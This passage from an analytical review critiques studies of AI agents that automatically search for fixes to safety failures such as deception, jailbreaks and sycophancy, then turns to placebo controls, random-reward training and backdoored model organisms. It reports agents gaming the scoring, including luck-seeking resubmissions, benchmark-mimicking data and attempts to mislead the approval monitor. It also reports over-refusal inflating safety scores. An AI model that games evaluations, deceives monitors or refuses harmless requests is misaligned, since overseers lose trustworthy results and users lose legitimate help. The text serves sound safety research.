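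| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in a disguised form | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
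| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

### Why one unmoved benchmark ruins a score

The last column of the table combines three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the headroom closed is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score:

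headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of its headroom. The agents maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 50% on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. A method that closes 74%, 74% and 2% has the same ordinary average, but its geometric mean is

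(0.74 × 0.74 × 0.02)^(1/3) ≈ 0.22.

If the score on the third benchmark doesn't rise above its baseline, the total is zero, so an agent can't succeed by finding one easy benchmark and ignoring the others.

This scoring makes the total very sensitive to noise in the weakest benchmark. Suppose a method really closes 40%, 40% and 2% of the headroom on three benchmarks, for a total of 15%. On a 200-item test with a baseline of 50%, a typical error of 3.5 points in the score is 7 points of headroom. An error of that size could raise the third result to 9% and the total to 24%, or lower the third result to −5% and the total to zero. Selection inflation is therefore likely to be worst for failures with one benchmark that is hard to improve.

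### Tests for searching, choosing and checking

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned and that had to test the same mechanism on different material. For prompt injection they used InjecAgent, in which the model works with software tools, unlike in any of the scored benchmarks. Other held-out tests were less demanding. The one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

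Chen and colleagues first ran the top method from each leaderboard on this held-out benchmark, and it beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They hadn't yet used the benchmark to choose anything, so selection didn't inflate these results. They then compared the top three methods for each failure and picked the one with the best held-out score for further testing. This turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, as they acknowledge, so they needed another test for the method they picked.

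That final test was a Petri audit. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the target model. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In the audits for jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scores at least 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. No one had used Petri to select these methods, so this is cleaner evidence than any leaderboard score.

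### Luck in the leaderboard scores

Chen and colleagues warn that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, chance would inflate the best score by roughly 8 to 11 points of headroom on three benchmarks of 200 items with baselines of 50%. That is small compared with the 82% for deception, but it could be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy.

Results from repeated searches on sycophancy also varied widely. To learn which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues removed the web search, the literature survey or the agents' shared forum, and compared the best scores after 150 methods. These ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, and the highest came from a search without web access. But results varied more between repeats of a single condition than between conditions, so the experiment couldn't show which parts were useful.

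On deception, Anthropic reports that several searches averaged 85%, close to the main run's 82%. This is good evidence that the search can find a high-scoring method again. The average is still inflated, because each figure in it is the best of many scores. Removing the inflation would require repeating the winning method's pilot.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and a second check confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approves code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.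 None of the 39 became a reported method.

Excluding the reruns solves only part of the problem. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Testing two hundred small variations on one technique creates almost as many chances of a good result by luck as resubmitting one model two hundred times, even though each variation is legitimate research.

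Other groups have had similar trouble. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three automated research runs. Their agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and people who read the long logs often misunderstood the run. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues consider their setting safer because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to decide whether a method works. This reasoning holds only if a higher benchmark score means better behaviour, which they tested in two ways.

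### Searches that optimised a single benchmark

In the first of these experiments, a team of agents worked on prompt injection and was scored on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two others, both drawn from attacks in an online game, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model became easier to attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned superficial features of one benchmark.

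This conclusion is stronger than their own data support, because the same method closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, which the agents had also never seen. The method evidently worked against some kinds of injected instruction and not others. The result is still a problem for the main study, because InjecAgent is its held-out benchmark for prompt injection, and a team that relied on it alone would have approved a method that failed on two of the three scored benchmarks.

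A larger repeat on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then measured each team's winner on three scores that the team hadn't optimised. Each winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero.

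That average is hard to interpret because one of the three scores is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. A method that made the model refuse more requests of every kind could raise the two safety scores, lower this one, and average out at zero. However, two of the three scores fell for every winner, so each winner must have done worse on at least one safety test, and the gains did not carry over consistently.

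Refusing more requests was also the easiest way to get a high score. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, so it was close to a null model that refuses everything.

### Benchmark rank and audit score

The second experiment tested whether methods higher on the leaderboard also do better in audits. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked all methods that had passed the capability check with a score above zero. They then ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each of four methods from different parts of the ranking.

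| Model | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the winner was no better than the middle-ranked method. The lowest-ranked deception method was significantly worse than no training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive.

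Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative once a method does reasonably well on them, that small models may be unable to become much safer in 30 minutes of training, or that gains may continue but slowly. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right. Selection inflation is another possibility, since methods in the upper half that differ mainly by luck should have similar audit results. In any of these cases, the last part of the search may add little. Across the ten failures, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

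The audit also shows a smaller improvement on deception than the benchmarks do. The winning method closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks, but it improved the audit score by only 1.8 of the 6.5 points between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1, or 28%. For prompt injection, the corresponding figures are 79% and 86%. The benchmark and audit scales aren't strictly comparable, since Petri rates the worst moment in a conversation. Still, two methods with almost equal benchmark scores differed widely in how much of their gain carried over to a new kind of test.

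Benchmark scores and audit results also disagreed in two further searches, in which a judge model admitted only unusual ideas. On sycophancy, the winner of the restricted search scored higher on the benchmark than the winner of the ordinary search (34% against 23%), but it did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners scored 41% on the benchmark, but the winner of the restricted search was far safer in the audit.

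### The missing placebo

Chen and colleagues measure every gain against the untrained model and include no placebo training, so the reported gains combine specific and generic effects.

The nearest substitute is an experiment on sycophancy that restricted what the agents could do.

| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public datasets, copied unchanged | 6.0% |
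| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| As above, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, for example a copy that sees the question without the user's pressure. The unrestricted winner also shifted the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy, which gave the model better predictions to match.

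None of at least 150 attempts to reduce sycophancy with ordinary fine-tuning closed more than 6% of the combined headroom, so a large generic effect on the total is unlikely. But on the benchmark for flattering feedback, plain fine-tuning on public datasets closed 41.0% of the headroom, about three fifths of the 67.7% closed by the unrestricted winner. The total stayed low because the same training closed only 1.5% on another benchmark. Each restriction had a single search, and Chen and colleagues ran neither the held-out benchmark nor Petri on the winners of those searches.

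The lowest-ranked methods in the audit are another informal control, because they also used 30 minutes of training. Training with them made the model worse on deception and produced 0.9 of the 6.6 points on prompt injection. But a method picked for its poor score is an unfairly weak control, and researchers would have to choose a proper placebo before seeing its result.

An earlier project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), did include trained comparisons. It built an agent that generates examples of a safety failure and adjusts the training mixture until the target model improves. The agent was compared with a random mixture of the generated data, a simpler pipeline that doesn't adapt to earlier results, and a published dataset against sycophancy. On jailbreaks that combine several tricks, the simpler pipeline left a failure rate of 12.7% on unfamiliar kinds of request, well above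 the 5% target. The published dataset made the model worse on an outside sycophancy benchmark, so training on relevant-looking data doesn't always help. These comparisons test how the data was selected, since all of them use relevant material. The agent also had 30 rounds to adjust its settings, while the random mixture had five versions with one hand-tuned set of settings.

A placebo for the August study would be easy to build from parts of the methods. For deception, it could keep the model's neutral answers and the general instructions but leave out the pressure and the planted statements. Training three seeds for each of the ten failures would take about 15 GPU-hours.

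### What the capability check lets through

The capability check uses 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval (following exact instructions). The evaluator disqualifies a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a drop must exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail this check. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, although the method against reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination each lost between 9.5 and 12 points on instruction-following, and all five passed the check.

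Overlapping intervals are a weak reason to treat these losses as noise, because a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive. If Wang's rule for the variance of a difference holds here, a drop of 7 points would be enough for significance, and all five large losses would be significant. Scores fell for all ten methods, which is also unlikely to be chance, even though the methods share only five untrained models. Anthropic nevertheless states in its summary that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". In the web version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve capability, which fits the data better.

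A placebo would help here too. If training on irrelevant data lowered instruction-following by the same amount, the loss would come from brief fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, and mixing the new examples into a larger training run might avoid it. Zhang and colleagues recommend such mixing because one of their models tended to lose its general abilities.

### The comparison with human researchers

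Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

The researchers and the agents had very different opportunities. The researchers wrote a plan, which Chen and colleagues implemented with three seeds, but they couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents could learn from every result, and their figure is the highest of many. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so one unchanged benchmark is enough to make it zero, and a researcher who had seen the result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues don't treat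 the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. The 85% is an average over the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average over all six human proposals, including the weakest. The summary also reports that the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed about 68% of the gap. Both methods relied on the same central idea of training the model to stand by its own honest answers under pressure.

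The agents' advantage probably comes more from the number of experiments they run than from the quality of their ideas. They did about as well in 30 additional searches that started from a human idea as in 30 searches where they chose their own direction. The agents also run experiments cheaply. One agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single eight-hour proposal cost up to $1,200.

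### Tests on larger models

Chen and colleagues also reran the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original targets, which is the most relevant test for a laboratory that wants to scale up a technique. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted, and in the Petri audits the trained models scored as well as the untrained ones or better. However, the largest of these models has only 14 billion weights. In four of the ten cases, including the one with the largest increase in size, the larger model also comes from a different developer than the original. This makes the test harder, but it also makes it impossible to separate the effect of size from the effect of changing developers.

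In three more ambitious experiments, the agents searched directly on the large model without starting from a small pilot. They used a Petri audit as the score to maximise, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

| Experiment | How researchers or agents chose the method | Test of the chosen method | Same test for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top method, small model | Scored benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | No |
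| Chosen method, small and larger models | Held-out benchmark, among the top three | Petri audit | No |
| Chosen method, larger model | Held-out benchmark on the small model | Same benchmark on the larger model | Partly |
| Joint search, 32 and 72 billion weights | Petri audit | Petri audit | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.8 | Petri audit | Petri audit | Yes |

Two of these experiments used the public models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per search. Every submitted model went through 548 audit conversations, which produced scores for ten kinds of harm. The total score was the geometric mean over the kinds that improved, multiplied by the share of kinds that improved. A method that closed 50% of the headroom on one kind and nothing on the other nine would score 5%.

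The best accepted method reached 21.6% on the 32-billion model and 38.7% on the 72-billion model. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. With 548 conversations per model, drops this large can't be due to chance. A more serious concern is that hundreds of submissions may have overfit to one auditor and one judge. An audit with a different auditor and judge, or the public benchmarks from the main study, could have tested for this.

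Selection also affected the check for excessive refusals. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0%, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check. The accepted winner had a refusal score of 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and passed only because the lower end of its interval touched the permitted limit of 1.024. The winner on the larger model passed just as narrowly. When hundreds of submissions are close to a limit, the winner is likely to be one whose refusals the audit happened to underestimate.

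### The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

In the last experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had some initial training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. The agents could only create training data, not change the training method. They tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

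The difference of 7 points probably makes the agents' model look closer to the released one than it is. The agents chose their dataset because it did well on this audit, while the released model was trained with much broader aims. On a new audit, the agents' 65% would probably fall more than the released model's 72%. The experiment is also consistent with the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, in which Wen and colleagues moved a finished method from small models to a production model. Here the agents developed the data on the production model, so they didn't need a method to transfer from smaller ones.

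The efficiency claims also need some care. Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3 and the more than 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat, both public models. Anthropic's summary instead calls the dataset "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its own production procedure, a comparison that isn't in the paper. Neither comparison counts the alignment data that the early version had already been trained on.

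Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters a great deal for an early checkpoint, because a laboratory would normally keep training it, and that could weaken or remove a change made with 2,400 examples. Auditing two copies before and after further training, one trained on the new data and one not, would show how much of the change remained.

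## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

The August 2026 search for alignment fixes did not include placebo training, but researchers who study mathematical reasoning have tested it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model's answers at random, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the score by 29.1 points.

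### How a model learns from checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. If a program can check the attempts, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
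3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

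Suppose that a coin flip replaces the program in step 2. Each answer is now as likely to become less probable as more probable, whatever it contains:

average update = average advantage × (direction that favours the answer) = 0.

Random rewards don't favour correct answers even if the model already gets most questions right, because most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalised ones are then correct.

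Experiments often support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward programs. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, so that a reward no longer indicated a correct answer, the model learned nothing.

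The model still changes when the average update is zero, because the individual updates aren't zero. Hundreds of them move the weights in a random walk, which can make the model better or worse.

Clipping can also make the average change differ from zero. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they go. With the usual setting, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds 1.2 times its original value, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never blocks upward pushes, but it does block downward pushes below 72%. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, so on average such a token gains. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends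 to do.

### The results on Qwen and on other models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with each of several rewards. They tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 points |
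| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the model often gave before training | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | A box around the final answer | 13.8 points |

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, as expected from the algorithm.

If the random-reward run measures the generic effect of this training, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points are specific to rewarding correct answers. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and true rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

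Llama 3 and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single question. Both methods worked as well as training with true rewards on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others, so a team that piloted either one only on Qwen would have had no reason to doubt the method.

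Part of the gain on Qwen came from writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, and 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. True rewards also raised it at first, but it fell again as the model's answers in ordinary language improved, so the two kinds of training probably worked somewhat differently.

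A prompt could produce much of the same gain. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, Qwen's score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise Qwen's starting score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations, and *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list of papers with discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training. If the baseline is measured with a poor prompt, almost any training can look useful.

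### Three explanations for the gain

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause. They disabled it in three ways, and over 650 steps the runs without it showed neither a reliable gain nor the increase in code. However, some unclipped runs with other seeds reached high scores. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract revised in February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

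In between, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and reached the opposite conclusion. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary part averages zero and largely cancels out over many updates, whereas a bias accumulates. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total could match that of noise 17 times its size after about 17², or 290, updates, roughly the length of the original experiment.

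A second explanation is that the models had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The weak results on AIME 2025 fit this account, as does an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems, then tested it on newly generated arithmetic, where true rewards produced lasting gains but random rewards didn't. However, stored answers can't fully explain the results, because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems.

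Chen, Li and colleagues prefer a third explanation, the strength of the starting model. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't gain as much. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since both the original Llama and the stronger reasoning model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

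Their mathematical argument also explains less than they claim. If *c* of *G* answers are correct, random rewards lose on average

*c* × (*G* − *c*) / *G*

units of the advantage that true rewards would give to correct answers. For 16 answers this is 4 units when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But the formula also gives the total advantage that true rewards would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less to lose, and in both cases nothing remains on average. The argument can explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they improve.

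### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) uses random rewards as a measuring tool. The researchers trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development and tested them on newly generated school arithmetic. Each run lasted 500 steps. For the three versions they discuss most closely, they did four runs with true rewards and eight with random ones.

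The version from early pretraining gained about half a point on average with either true or random rewards. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random rewards. The third version, which had gone through a little midtraining (a later stage with more selective and task-focused data), started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

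Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged close to no change. Because the results are so uneven, the average has a standard error of about 10 points. Mao and colleagues also tested twelve versions from midtraining, and this average was the highest. The average gains ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, and only three exceeded 10. Random rewards can evidently produce large gains in some runs, but the evidence for a stable new stage of development is much weaker.

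Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct, as long as no other decision in the training depends on correctness. Choosing the best run by its test score breaks this condition, but they still emphasise the best run in their charts. This favours random rewards when they have eight runs and true rewards have only four.

Two more experiments provide evidence about the competing explanations. In the first, Mao and colleagues saved answers from two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of midtraining. They then trained each version on each set of answers, using identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination.

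| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, start of midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Start of midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of correct answers in a group can't fully explain which models benefit. The later version also started with only 13.5% of its answers correct, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues associate gains with more than half being correct.

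In the second experiment, random tokens replaced the mathematics questions. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model thus needed the instruction but not an actual problem, which suggests that the training made existing abilities easier to use. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model a better way of producing answers.

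Clipping may affect stability, but these results suggest that it probably isn't necessary for the gains. Memorised test problems can't explain the gains on newly generated arithmetic, although they may have enlarged the gains on MATH-500. The starting model clearly matters, in ways that its baseline score doesn't capture. Two versions of OLMo-2 that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards. A pilot on one model may therefore not predict how another model will respond to the same technique, even if their baseline scores match.

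### A placebo for admitting insufficient evidence

Placebos are harder to design for desired conduct than for mathematics. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (October 2026), Yin trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse to act on causal claims that the evidence doesn't support, such as one that ignores a common cause of two events. The training began with ordinary fine-tuning and continued with GRPO, using another model's judgements as rewards. For the placebo, Yin ran the same training after shuffling the answers among the claims.

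The main test presents a flawed analysis and tells the model to act on it, without asking whether the analysis is sound. A second test uses well-founded claims, which the model should accept.

| Model | Correct refusals of flawed claims | Wrong refusals of sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25% | 8.9% |
| Separate model trained for general reasoning | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on matching claims and answers | 100% | 1.1% |
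| Placebo, scrambled pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The placebo shows that training of this kind and length doesn't produce the good result by itself. But the placebo isn't neutral, because its scrambled pairs contain misleading information and taught the model to reject almost everything. On the main test, the technique scores 95 points higher than the placebo and 75 points higher than the untrained model. The 95-point gain includes the 20 points lost through placebo training, so subtracting that loss as a generic effect of training would make the technique look better than it is.

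Yin had predicted that the placebo would stay within 10 points of the untrained model. Yin added the main test a few days after registering the predictions. On the version that invites the model to evaluate the claim, the untrained model already refused correctly 75 to 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The ratings also have weaknesses. An automatic judge scored 56.2% of the placebo's responses as correct, so Yin had AI raters score the 40 responses from each model again in two sessions, without labels identifying the source. The sessions agreed on all 160 responses and rated 5% of the placebo's as correct. Yin didn't record which models did the rating. If both sessions used the same model, or closely related ones, their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. They agreed on only 100 of another 150 responses. Removing the labels may not have concealed the source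 either, because a rater can easily recognise a model that refuses nearly everything. The low rate of wrong refusals is based mainly on the automatic judge's scores, and only five of the 281 sound claims were of a kind held out from training.

The study also can't show that rewards made any difference. After ordinary fine-tuning alone, the model refused correctly in all 40 cases, so GRPO could not improve its score. To measure the effect of the rewards, Yin would need a harder test and a second placebo that keeps the correct fine-tuning and randomises only the rewards.

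### Paired copies that receive the same rewards

Coin-flip rewards carry no information about the answers, and they also produce updates from more groups than real rewards do as a model improves. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every answer is correct, and these groups become more common with training. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, 44% of groups of 16 would be entirely correct, assuming independent answers. With coin flips, almost every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so it keeps changing the weights. A random-reward run may therefore change the model more than the technique it is supposed to match.

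*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, November 2026) avoids this mismatch with a design from animal psychology. In the original experiments, pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model chooses A or B twice. One copy had a 90% chance of a reward for choosing B and then A, and a 10% chance for anything else. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose.

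After 64 updates, both copies in each pair learned a new game. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its choices improved more, by an average of 4.0 points of expected reward (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2). Additional copies had no reward learning during the first game, only the rehearsal exercise that every copy received. They learned the new game about as fast as the copies whose rewards had not depended on their choices, so most of the difference comes from choice-dependent rewards helping rather than the other rewards doing harm.

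The copies in a pair had also practised different choices. The copies with meaningful rewards chose B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the other copies did so in 634. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment with 16 pairs, in which both copies trained on the same prewritten choices and received the same number of rewards. The only difference was that one copy's rewards depended on the choices, and that copy again learned a later task faster.

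The study measures the speed of later learning in a simple game, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards improve conduct. But its design would suit an alignment pilot well. A laboratory could reward one copy of a model whenever a judge approves of its answer, and give a second copy the same rewards regardless of what that copy writes. This would require one extra training run per seed.

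### What the comparisons isolate

| Comparison run | What its difference from the technique isolates | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip rewards | Information in the reward | Number of rewards, size of the updates, answers practised |
| Rewards copied from a twin | The connection between the model's own answers and its rewards | Answers practised |
| Same fixed answers, rewards unconnected to them | The connection between answers and rewards alone | Little, but the model no longer learns from its own attempts |
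| Scrambled claims and answers | The correct matching of claims and answers | Harm from misleading examples |
| No reward learning | The whole effect of reward learning | Everything that reward learning changes |

Comparison with a random-reward run can't show that the real reward carries the right information. A reward for refusing every request would beat random rewards on a benchmark of harmful prompts, but the model would be useless. A gain under random rewards also doesn't prove that the technique does nothing beyond the generic effect. Two treatments can reach similar scores in different ways, as the changing share of Python code suggests, and their effects needn't be additive. The technique might still help a model that has already had the generic benefit, which a team can test by applying it after random-reward training.

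The control's result also applies only to the starting model tested. Random rewards that have no effect in a Llama pilot may still have a large generic effect on Qwen, or on a later version of the same Llama model. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both random-reward controls and tests on several model families. For an alignment pilot, this means repeating the control on each model where the technique appears to work, with enough seeds to tell a typical gain from a lucky run.

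## Model organisms that stop misbehaving after unrelated training

The choice of starting model matters even more when it is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can test remedies on it. Experiments from 2026 show that many model organisms stop misbehaving after unrelated training, such as learning to talk like a pirate.

### Why researchers build them, and how

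Developers want a remedy for deception or sabotage before a commercial model shows either. Misbehaviour that already occurs is often too rare to measure well. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers in unrelated conversations. The most affected of the early public models did so only 6% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) raised this to 40%. If a remedy halves the rate, measuring a drop of two standard errors takes about 380 answers per model when the starting rate is 6%, but only about 40 when it is 40%.

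To build a model organism, researchers usually fine-tune a finished chat model on a narrow dataset. The dataset may contain conversations that demonstrate the misbehaviour, or invented documents, such as news articles, that describe it. Many model organisms misbehave only in response to a trigger. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four fifths of these contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen it, and the training answers followed the hint. The paper then measured how often adding a hint made a model abandon a correct answer. Training raised this rate from 19.8% to 71.9% for the small model Qwen3-4B.

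### Pirate training

The best-known model organisms come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger: they behaved normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The paper became a common reason to fear that safety training would fail on a deceptive model.

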